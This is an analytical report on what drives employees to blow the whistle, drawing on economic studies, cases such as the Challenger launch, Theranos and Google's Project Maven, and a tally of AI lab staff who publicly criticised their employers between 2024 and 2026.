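The SEC now runs its own reward program, which Congress created in 2010. It has paid whistleblowers nearly $2 billion since 2012, including $279 million in a single case, according to *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (Errico, Leonelli and Raghunandan, 2025). The paper is about whether authorities treat complaints equally. If officials respond less to some groups of employees, those employees have less reason to expect that reporting will work, whatever the reward.

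Many employees may never consider the reward. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know that regulators have whistleblowing programs. Those who know may doubt that anyone will investigate or fear retaliation. The programs pay for evidence of specific offenses, such as fraud against the government or investors, so a warning that a company is lawfully building something dangerous would normally earn nothing.

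### Stock options and silence

Money can also discourage reporting. Suppose an employee has options to buy 1,000 of her company's shares at $50 each. Fraudulent accounts have pushed the share price up to $60, so she could make $10,000 by using the options. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the revelation of a fraud. That fall would take the price to $48, and she would make nothing by using her options. A colleague with $10,000 of ordinary shares would lose only $2,000.

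This loss works differently from retaliation. In the earlier inequality, an observer speaks if $pB > qC$. Now let $L$ be what her equity would lose if the fraud came out. She suffers this loss only if speaking succeeds, so the condition becomes

$$p(B - L) > qC$$

If $L$ is larger than $B$, the left side is negative and she stays silent even if there is no chance of retaliation. Anonymity doesn't change this, because her options lose their value whether or not anyone learns who reported the fraud. Colleagues with options would lose money too, which may make reporting feel even more disloyal.

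Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs of this in company records. According to Fortune (2017), they studied 663 firms that had faced litigation for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The finance magazine CFO gives the main averages, as a percentage of each company's shares:

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees |
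|---|---|
| Misreporting firms | 2.49% |
| Comparison firms | 1.62% |
| Misreporting firms with a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting firms without a whistleblower | 2.44% |

Misreporting firms granted more stock options than the comparison firms. Among the misreporting firms, those that avoided whistleblowing allegations had granted 78 percent more options than those that faced allegations. Call and colleagues think managers grant options partly to discourage whistleblowing.

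The published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls this evidence "largely circumstantial". The firms could differ in many other ways. A young, fast-growing company may pay staff largely in options because it is short of cash, and may also be under more pressure to exaggerate its results. It probably has fewer employees than an established company, and so fewer people who might notice and report fraud. Staff who accept options instead of salary may also believe in the company more strongly and be slower to suspect it.

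Call and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by comparing misreporting firms with themselves in other years, and found that the firms granted more options while misreporting. This comparison rules out permanent differences between companies, but a firm hiding bad results may also have less cash for salaries at the time. The comparison also covers only when firms grant options, so the link between options and silence still depends on comparing different misreporting firms.

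The effect of equity isn't clear in theory either. Dyck and colleagues considered whether employees with valuable options would instead monitor the company more closely, because they have a stake in its health. They found no sign of this when they counted employees at firms with large option holdings among the people with money at risk. Equity probably makes some people keep quiet about a fraud that supports the share price, but the 78 percent difference isn't a reliable measure of the size of this effect.

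### Making dismissal less costly

The clearest evidence on retaliation comes from unemployment insurance. US states set their own benefits, and a large increase means that a dismissed worker loses less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used such increases to test whether employees report more when losing their job would hurt less. Their measure was the number of complaints about workplace safety that employees filed with the regulator. The reasoning goes like this:

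1. When benefits rise, $C$, the cost of retaliation, falls for workers in that state. The hazards in their workplaces stay the same.
2. Workplaces where benefits haven't risen show how complaints would have changed anyway. If complaints rise from 100 to 120 where benefits went up and from 100 to 110 elsewhere, the increase attributable to benefits is about 10.
3. The extra complaints could be baseless. But violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of them had merit.
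4. If fear of dismissal is the reason, the effect should be larger where retaliation is more likely. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found it concentrated in firms with worse employee relations, weaker internal controls and weaker monitoring.

A state may raise benefits while workers are becoming more assertive for other reasons, and step 2 wouldn't fully remove that problem. Step 4 helps, because a general rise in assertiveness should also have increased complaints at firms that treat their employees well.

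A seminar abstract of the same study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law preventing all job losses among whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. No state has had such a law, so the figure extrapolates from partial changes in benefits to complete protection. The increase would be substantial, but from a low base. In the 2010 federal survey, 359 of the 3,770 employees who saw wrongdoing, or 9.5 percent, reported it externally. A 36.9 percent increase would raise that to about 13 percent.

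In the same survey, fear of reprisal had no detectable effect on whether people reported. The unemployment insurance study is better evidence on this point because it doesn't depend on what people say afterwards about their fears. The risk of losing a job evidently deters some people, but it isn't the main reason most observers stay silent.

### Speaking out or leaving quietly

Higher unemployment benefits make being fired less damaging but don't make it much easier to resign, because people who resign usually can't claim them. A better outside option, such as a good job offer, helps in both cases.

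| Change | Cost of being fired for speaking | Cost of leaving quietly | Evidence on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment benefits | Lower | Mostly unchanged | More safety complaints; probably causal |
| Larger reward | Unchanged, but the reward may cover it | Unchanged | 6.9 percent more lawsuits; probably causal |
| More stock options | Higher, if leavers forfeit them | Higher, if leavers forfeit them | Fewer whistleblowing allegations; correlation only |
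| Better job offers | Lower, unless new employers object | Lower | Mostly indirect |

Some indirect evidence on job offers comes from financial analysts, who don't work for the companies they cover. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the analysts who revealed a fraud had "All Star" status in an annual ranking, compared with about 10 percent of the other analysts covering the same companies. All Stars are in high demand among investment banks, so they had excellent outside options. But they were also more credible and may have been better at spotting fraud.

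Among employees, the best example of a secure career is Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG. He forced the company to reveal its problems, left within a month and was running another company within a year. Dyck and colleagues found no subordinates who protected their reputations this way. They suggest that a subordinate's best protection is to change jobs as soon as possible without blowing the whistle. Fraud records leave out people who quit and say nothing, so they can't show how many did this.

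If new jobs are easier to find, both public criticism and quiet departures could increase. Suppose 100 employees at a company have a serious concern. In a poor job market, 10 of them leave and one of those speaks out. In a good market, 40 leave and two of those speak out. The number of public critics doubles, but the share of leavers who speak falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. A researcher who counted only the critics would conclude that outside options encourage people to speak, while one who surveyed only the leavers would conclude that they discourage it.

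The balance should depend on how future employers treat someone who has spoken out. Many of the whistleblowers that Dey and colleagues traced found equivalent work, but about a third changed industry to get their next job. An accountant can change industry without starting again, but an engineer whose skills are useful to only a handful of companies would lose much more if those companies preferred not to hire her.

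## Engineers and technology workers who spoke out before the AI labs

Roger Boisjoly spent a year telling his managers at Morton Thiokol that the seals on the space shuttle's boosters could fail. He was taking a risk, because few companies need an expert on rocket seals. Engineers at other companies have taken similar risks. But engineers mostly act on their concerns inside the company, and outsiders usually learn of this only after a disaster or a leak.

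### Cases from five companies

Boisjoly was a senior scientist who had alerted management to the problem with the seals by January 1985, according to *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020). In a memo that July, he warned the vice-president of engineering of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a task force, but Boisjoly later said it lacked resources and management support, according to GlobalSpec.

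The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers tried to stop it during a conference call. In an essay on the Online Ethics Center's *Ethical Decisions* page, he blames the decision to launch on a private discussion that Thiokol's managers held off the line. One of them told the vice-president to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly's supervisor had countersigned the July memo but said nothing on the call. All seven crew members died. Boisjoly testified to the commission that investigated, and later wrote that the engineers had suffered punishment "in varying degrees" for their testimony. Hardly anyone outside the industry would know of him if the managers had postponed the launch.

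The table compares him with five other people who became well known for speaking out.

| Person | Job | Duty to check quality or risk | Seniority and time at the company | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly, Morton Thiokol | Engineer specializing in seals | Yes, for the seals | Senior; about five years | Managers, then a presidential commission |
| John Barnett, Boeing | Quality manager | Yes | Manager; about 30 years | Managers, then federal regulators, then the press |
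| Erika Cheung, Theranos | Laboratory associate | Partly; she ran quality checks on blood tests | New graduate; under a year | Managers, then a federal regulator after she left |
| Tyler Shultz, Theranos | Research engineer | Partly; he worked on testing the devices | New graduate; under a year | Chief executive, a state regulator under a false name, then a newspaper |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Product manager working on misinformation | Yes, for some harms to users | Mid-career; about two years | A newspaper and the SEC, then television under her own name |
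| Timnit Gebru, Google | Co-leader of a team researching AI ethics | Yes, for ethical risks | Senior; about two years | A research paper and internal complaints, then a public dispute |

All six had at least some duty to check quality or risk, which fits the survey evidence that people with such a duty are more likely to report. Their jobs also gave them evidence that colleagues lacked. But, like the fraud records, this list leaves out people with similar duties who kept quiet.

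Boeing also provides a partial exception. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, worked in production rather than quality control. In 2018, before either of the MAX crashes, he urged the head of the program to stop the line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. He testified to Congress in 2019, after he retired. Sam Salehpour, who told a Senate hearing in 2024 about gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage, fits the usual pattern because he was a quality engineer.

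Seniority and tenure vary too much across these cases to predict anything. The cases only partly support the idea that newcomers go outside the company while veterans try internal channels first. Cheung and Shultz left Theranos within a year and went to regulators, while Barnett spent years complaining internally. But Cheung and Shultz had both raised their concerns with managers before they contacted a regulator, and Haugen went outside despite being experienced.

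Some of the six had unusual financial support. Shultz's grandfather was on the Theranos board, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Haugen has said she could afford to speak partly because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. Cheung spoke out without such support, so money helps but isn't necessary.

Gebru's case is the closest to those at today's AI labs. The paper *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* says that Google fired her while she was trying to publish research on the risks of large language models. Google said that she had resigned. Publishing was part of her job, so she could criticize the technology in public by doing her work, and she already had an audience. An engineer who maintains servers has neither advantage. This may be one reason researchers appear more often than engineers on lists of public critics.

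A larger collection of cases shows similar patterns. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, collected public information on whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 87 percent appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, and the whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external bodies over time. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, but this figure is probably a poor guide to whistleblowers in general, because anonymous ones rarely leave enough public information for a case study.

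### What software engineers do about ethical concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied less famous people. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and left the word "ethical" undefined. They recruited through Twitter, programming forums, ethics discussion channels and a developer meetup, received 115 responses between May and August 2022, and then interviewed 21 of the respondents. The study shows what happened to engineers who had concerns, but it can't show how common such concerns are, because people with a story to tell were more likely to volunteer.

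The most common worries were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). A few people mentioned the environment, job losses or inequality. The concerns differed even more in how much of the business they called into question:

| Object of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The firm investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
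| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client dismissed the concern, the manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A whole product | A telecommunications device that the engineer suspected was used for government surveillance | He felt powerless because it was already in use, and did less work |
| The company's purpose | Payday lending | The employee thought that raising it would mean asking the founders to close the business |

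Engineers who reported bugs had a good chance of being heard because the company also wanted the bugs fixed, but those who objected to the company's reason for existing had almost no chance. An engineer or safety researcher who thinks an AI lab should slow down or stop has the second kind of concern, though the safety researcher can also raise narrower problems that her employer has asked her to find.

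Respondents more often avoided the work than exposed it, which can obstruct a project without any public criticism. One deliberately wrote a poor program for getting around spam filters. Another refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told a manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Others changed projects, resigned or turned down job offers. One man collected documents to take to the FBI but never took them.

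Seniority mattered mainly because it gave people more ways to avoid the work. One respondent said his rank and the many other projects open to him made it easier to move. Another suggested rising into management and changing things from there, but said anyone who did this would have to compromise their ideals heavily on the way. The interviews included seven senior, five mid-level and nine junior people, too few to test whether rank makes engineers more outspoken.

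Immigration status leaves some engineers less free than their salaries and the demand for their skills suggest. Workers on the US H-1B visa who lose a job must find another quickly or leave the country, and one interviewee said he would never quit without a new job ready. Visas can help explain a difference between engineers and safety staff in speaking out only if engineers are more likely to hold them, or if safety staff more easily find new employers to sponsor them.

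People said that financial security also made it easier to act, whether it came from savings, low debt, parents who could help or having no dependents. One man no longer needed his paycheck after he received life insurance money when his father died. Financial security makes retaliation less damaging, but it also makes it easier to leave quietly, as many of these engineers did.

Some of the 21 interviewees found it harder to object when their boss was friendly, and one said working remotely made him care less about his manager's opinion. Experiments on closeness to a wrongdoer found something similar. Only one interviewee worked for a "Big Tech" company at the time, so conditions at a large AI lab may be quite different.

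Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could be used for surveillance, 74 percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The sample wasn't random, and people overestimate their own courage in hypothetical questions, so the share who would actually resist is probably lower than 26 percent.

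Personal background may also matter. Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) and found that women, people of color and disabled people reported more ethical concerns and felt more able to address them. This is surprising if power determines who speaks, since these groups usually have less of it. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so differences between countries and employers could explain part of the result.

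### The petition against Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. Most staff outside the cloud division didn't know about the contract until the following February, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

Nine infrastructure engineers in that division were among the first to resist. They refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically isolates a customer's computers and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources said that a top executive then postponed the feature, and another said that the engineers had reduced its scope. The current and former employees who described the refusal wouldn't name the engineers, but they called the refusal a catalyst for the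 larger protests.

The nine were influential within Google, but Bloomberg noted that other engineers could easily have built the feature. Their power probably came from their colleagues' respect and the risk that the protest would spread.

Google workers leaked information about Maven to the media and then signed an open letter against it, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). By early April, more than 3,100 people had signed the letter, including dozens of senior engineers, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The total later passed 4,000, roughly 5 percent of full-time staff. Press reports don't break the signers down by occupation, so it is impossible to calculate a representation ratio for engineers.

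About a dozen Google employees resigned over the contract, according to a Gizmodo report that Fortune (2018) summarized. That is about 0.3 percent of the number who signed the letter. One of them, Tyler Breisacher, spoke under his own name. He was a software developer who joined in 2011 and worked on Google's infrastructure. He complained that management had communicated poorly about the contract and how customers were using Google's software.

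In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google also published principles that ruled out work on weapons, although it kept pursuing other defense contracts. The protest almost certainly influenced the decision, but it is harder to say how much the refusals, the petition, the resignations and the bad publicity each contributed.

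Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, studied Maven alongside other protests of the period. A later paper, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), summarizes his explanation for such successes, which is that AI workers share a coherent culture and have skills scarce enough to give them bargaining power. Widder and colleagues object that this describes a privileged part of the field. None of the people in their study who worked on AI considered themselves organized, and one who had tried to organize a union was doing it alone. Employees' bargaining power can also decline. It appeared limited when Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

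A survey of machine-learning researchers suggests that more opponents of military work would refuse to do it than would protest against it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 115 of the 289 researchers asked about military surveillance opposed others working on it. Of those 115, 74 percent said they would avoid working on such a project themselves and 62 percent said they would sign a petition. Of the 40 who opposed others working on military logistics, 72 percent said they would avoid the work and 52 percent said they would sign a petition.

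A quarter of all the researchers asked about surveillance said they would sign a petition, about five times the share of Google staff who signed the Maven letter. The comparison is rough, because Google's workforce includes salespeople and many others who aren't AI researchers. Still, some of the gap very likely exists because people don't always do what they say they would.

### Why engineers may keep quiet

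No study has compared how often engineers and other staff at the same technology company speak out. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, call the role of AI developers in making the technology responsible "underexplored". The cases and interviews suggest four reasons for silence, but they can't show how much each matters.

**A narrow view of the whole system.** An engineer who works on one part of a product may not know what the rest does or who will use it. Google staff couldn't object to Maven until they learned it existed. Even developers who know what they are building may overlook the ethical questions it raises. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they often didn't realize how many ethical decisions they made. But specialization helps when the danger is in the part the engineer works on. Because Boisjoly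 worked on the seals, he knew more about them than the managers who overruled him.

**Distance from the harm.** Cheung handled real patients' blood samples, so she could picture who would suffer from a false result. People who write logistics software for an army, or keep computers running for customers they never meet, have a harder time picturing the victims, which may make them less likely to protest. Google's own protests fit this explanation. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day strike over sexual harassment at the company, about five times as many as had signed the Maven letter. But the strike followed months of organizing, which may also explain its size, and the nine cloud engineers acted even though their feature was several steps away from any drone strike.

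**Professional norms.** Software engineers learn to care about quality, which one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees called "the core of ethics". This norm encourages them to report bugs but gives them little reason to question the purpose of a well-made product. Formal codes of ethics don't seem to give them that reason either. Olson and colleagues cite research finding that the code of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, had limited influence on decisions. Engineers may also accept that some choices belong to managers. At Thiokol, the instruction to think like a manager rather than an engineer turned a technical objection into one consideration in a business decision.

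Diffusion of responsibility can keep engineers from protesting, because each believes someone else is responsible. An engineer may also expect someone else to build the product if he refuses, so that protesting would lose him a job and change nothing. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired somebody else. He then wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

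The Maven letter rejected both ideas. Its signers wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", according to TechRepublic's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department*. A petition also reduces the practical problem, because thousands of engineers are much harder to replace than one.

Engineers who overcome all four obstacles may still not appear in any record of public dissent. Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, dates the nine engineers' refusal to June 21, 2018, the day Bloomberg reported it, months after it happened. If Bloomberg's sources had said nothing, the archive would have no entry for the refusal and would understate how much Google's infrastructure engineers dissented.

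## AI lab employees who spoke publicly under their own names

The list below covers current and former lab employees who, between January 2024 and October 2026, publicly criticized the conduct of their employer or the AI industry under their own names. These critics are easier to count than the engineers who refused to build Google's air gap, because the critics gave their names.

This rule leaves out several well-known people:

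- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and left the following May. Weeks later, TIME reported that he had not commented publicly.
- Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he complained that the company had grown hesitant to publish research critical of AI, but he reportedly did so in an internal message.
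- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that there was about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. That is an estimate of danger, not a criticism of anyone's conduct.
- Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor it. He did so on OpenAI's own website.

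The first 14 people in the table worked on safety or policy, and the last five did not. A dash means that the information is unknown or that the person stayed and so has no next job.

| Person and lab | Role and seniority | Time at the lab | Employed or departed | Next position | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Co-led the superalignment team | About 3 years | Left May 2024 | Safety research at Anthropic | Products came before safety |
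| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Governance researcher | About 2 years | Left April 2024 | AI forecasting nonprofit | Reckless race to build AGI |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | Superalignment researcher | About 3 years | Left February 2024 | – | Products came before safety; no accountability |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Superalignment researcher | About 1 year | Reportedly fired April 2024 | Investment fund | Labs unprepared for superintelligence |
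| Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, OpenAI | Alignment researchers | – | Departed | – | Limits on warning the public |
| Ramana Kumar, Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | – | Departed | – | Limits on warning the public |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Leads an interpretability team | – | Employed | – | Limits on warning the public |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Led the Safeguards Research Team | 2 to 3 years | Left February 2026 | Writing and poetry | Pressure to set values aside |
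| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Alignment science lead | – | Employed | – | No plan for aligning superintelligence |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Leads the Cognitive Oversight team | – | Employed | – | Commercial pressure to keep building |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Oversaw safety reports | Over 3 years | Left 2026 | – | Careless, hurried culture |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Alignment researcher | – | Departed | – | Race to build misaligned AI |
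| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Junior researcher on training | 4 months | Left September 2026 | Campaigning for regulation | Reckless race to superintelligence |
| Suchir Balaji, OpenAI | Researcher | Almost 4 years | Left August 2024 | None; he died that November | Copyright |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Research economist | About 2 years | Left February 2026 | – | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | Led hardware and robotics | Over 1 year | Left March 2026 | – | Pentagon agreement |
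| Benjamin De Kraker, xAI | Engineer | – | Left February 2025 | – | Pressure to delete a post about xAI's model |

The list is probably incomplete, because journalists may never notice someone who posts a complaint to a few hundred followers. Mrinank Sharma may not belong on the list. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had just wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so much interest. Including him hardly changes the share of speakers who were safety and policy staff, which is 14 of 19 (74 percent) with him and 13 of 18 (72 percent) without him.

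### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create a process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and watchdog groups, and to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public after that process failed. The last request follows the sequence that Near and Miceli described, in which people go outside the organization after an internal complaint fails.

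Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI. The other two, one current and one former employee, came from DeepMind, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were among the anonymous six.

All seven named signers had worked on safety or governance. The letter doesn't list the jobs of the six anonymous signers. If none of them worked in either area, safety and governance staff would make up 7 of the 13 signers, or 54 percent, so a list of named speakers could overstate the share of safety and governance staff among those who speak out.

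The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, as the signers claimed, but they were also warning mainly about harm that hadn't happened yet. Kokotajlo told TIME that existing whistleblower protections didn't apply because there were no rules about many of the dangerous things the companies could do. The lack of rules also leaves worried employees with fewer violations to report.

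Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the signers had made the company less safe. He argued on X that safety work depends on other teams trusting safety staff to keep their confidences. Engineers who expect safety researchers to go to the newspapers may stop showing them problems. This gives safety staff a reason to stay silent that most engineers don't have, but it is a good reason only if the company acts on what they find.

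### Complaints from the safety teams

Several of the OpenAI critics said the company had come to put products first. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders said he had joined in 2021 hoping that the company would deal with hard questions about AI and power, such as whether democracy could survive if machines did people's work. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he thought OpenAI had put those questions off in favor of the next product.

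Platformer's article describes a similar cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritizes their work for a while. Executives then lose interest, and some of those people speak out. If this is right, safety staff become public critics partly because their employer gave them a responsibility and later made it harder to carry out. Infrastructure engineers are less likely to have that experience, because a lab racing to build larger models needs more infrastructure.

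Most of the safety staff who left OpenAI did so quietly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Besides Leike and Sutskever, Goldman names eight people who left and reports no criticism from any of them. If Kokotajlo's count includes himself, Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, about 4 of the roughly 14 who left had publicly criticized the company or the industry by the time of the article. That rate is very high compared with those found in whistleblowing research.

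The critics also differed in how much their jobs let them see. Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Financial Express quotes at length, he argued against "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted labs to plan the way nuclear plants and airports do, with several layers of protection, so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's work on the 12 launches left him well placed to judge whether it does so often enough, though outsiders can't check his judgment.

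**Seniority.** At least six of the 19 speakers led or co-led a team: Leike, Sharma, Nanda, Hubinger, Marks and Kalinowski. That is probably a larger share than in the overall workforce. The three who spoke while still employed were all team leaders working on safety. This fits the theory that people speak more freely when they are hard to replace, but there are only three cases, and two of those people were responding to Coxon rather than starting a dispute.

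**Tenure.** Few of the speakers had spent more than about three years at their lab, but the labs have grown so fast that three years is a long time there. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that OpenAI had 770 employees late in 2023, up from 375 that February, so at least half had been there less than a year. Saunders had joined in 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2022. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least 82 percent of its staff had arrived within those 21 months. Sharma, who joined in 2023, was almost certainly there longer than most of his colleagues.

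The named critics therefore don't support the idea that newcomers take their concerns outside the company while veterans complain internally. How long they had worked there may matter less than when they joined. People who joined OpenAI before ChatGPT chose what was still mainly a research lab, so they had more reason to feel that the company had changed its purpose than someone hired in 2024 to work on a product.

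After publicly criticizing OpenAI, Leike went on to lead safety research at Anthropic. Others, such as Sharma, left the industry. A lab that presents itself as careful has good reason to hire someone who has criticized a rival's approach to safety. An engineer who had publicly objected to training more powerful models would probably find it harder to get hired, because all the labs train them.

### Whether Coxon worked on safety

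Coxon, the best-known critic of 2026, almost certainly did not work on safety. The columnists Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa write in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. That agrees with Nolan's description of Coxon's work, and none of the main press accounts puts him on a safety team.

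KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he told the New York City Council's October 2026 hearing on AI risks that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He is therefore a strong counter-example to the claim that only safety staff warn of catastrophe. He may also count as an infrastructure engineer, depending on how much of his work was engineering, since that group includes people who build training systems.

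His position at Anthropic was also unusual in that he had less to lose than a colleague with years invested there. He was 27 and "relatively junior", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

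In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid of what the pressure to race would do later. Thousands of his colleagues in technical jobs could have made the same complaint, because it didn't depend on having seen a particular failure. Differences in what safety staff and engineers see at work therefore can't explain why so few of them did.

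### Critics with other complaints

The other four speakers from outside safety raised different subjects. Balaji, who had helped gather training data, told *The New York Times* in October 2024 that OpenAI had broken copyright law. Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Kalinowski left over the company's agreement with the Pentagon because she thought domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons had needed more deliberation. De Kraker resigned from xAI, saying it had told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post that ranked its latest model below some of its rivals.

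Kalinowski is the clearest counter-example from hardware. She was a senior manager who had previously led development of augmented-reality glasses at Meta, so she had more potential employers outside the AI labs than a specialist in training very large models would. Her case fits the prediction that good outside options make people freer to speak, although those options would also have let her leave without speaking publicly.

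Balaji collected training data, and his complaint about who owns it came from that work, just as many safety staff's complaints come from theirs. The four cases suggest that employees outside safety speak publicly, but often about subjects other than AI safety.

Whether safety staff dominate therefore depends on the kind of complaint. Of the 15 speakers who were concerned about dangerous AI or the freedom to warn about it, 14 worked on safety or policy, while none of the four with other complaints did. Someone who follows only the debate about catastrophe will conclude that engineers are silent, even if some are speaking about copyright or war. But none of the 19 is known to have had the job of keeping a computing cluster running, so this search found no exception to that part of the claim.

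### How over-represented safety staff are

Safety staff's share of the workforce is the hardest part of the representation ratio to find. None of the labs appears to publish how many people work on safety and policy, so the best estimate comes from Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI.

*A narrow definition* includes only people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 such people is 3.9 percent of 770 employees. Seven of OpenAI's 11 named speakers fit this definition. Robinson does not, because that work was on safety reports and launches.

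*A broad definition* of safety staff also includes people who test current products, write safety reports or work on policy. Kokotajlo left out people who worked on the safety of existing models, and Goldman notes that OpenAI had such staff. Robinson counts as safety staff under this definition, which brings the total to 8 of the 11 speakers. The share of the workforce that meets this definition is unknown, so the table shows results for 10 and 30 percent.

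| Definition of safety staff | Share of OpenAI's speakers | Share of its workforce | Representation ratio | Missing speakers needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 64% (7 of 11) | 3.9% | 16 | 169 |
| Broad, low guess | 73% (8 of 11) | 10% | 7.3 | 69 |
| Broad, high guess | 73% (8 of 11) | 30% | 2.4 | 16 |

The last column gives the number of critics from other teams who would have to be missing from the list for safety staff to be no more common among speakers than among employees. For example, the high guess is that safety staff are 30 percent of employees. The 8 safety speakers would be 30 percent of about 27 speakers, so the list of 11 would have to be missing about 16 people.

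Safety staff are clearly over-represented among the people on this list. Under the broad definition, they would be no more likely than other employees to speak publicly only if they made up 73 percent of OpenAI's workforce, which is not plausible. The size of the difference is much less certain. Safety staff were about 6 times as likely as other employees to speak publicly under the high guess, 24 times under the low guess and 43 times under the narrow definition.

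The narrow estimate has serious weaknesses, although it looks the most precise. Its headcount of 30 is one former employee's recollection. The speakers are also counted over almost three years but the staff at a single moment, and some of the "Right to Warn" signers had left OpenAI before then. Replacing the 30 with the 16 who remained in August 2024 would be a mistake, and would almost double the ratio, to 31. People who resigned and spoke out would still count as speakers but not as staff, so their leaving would itself raise the ratio.

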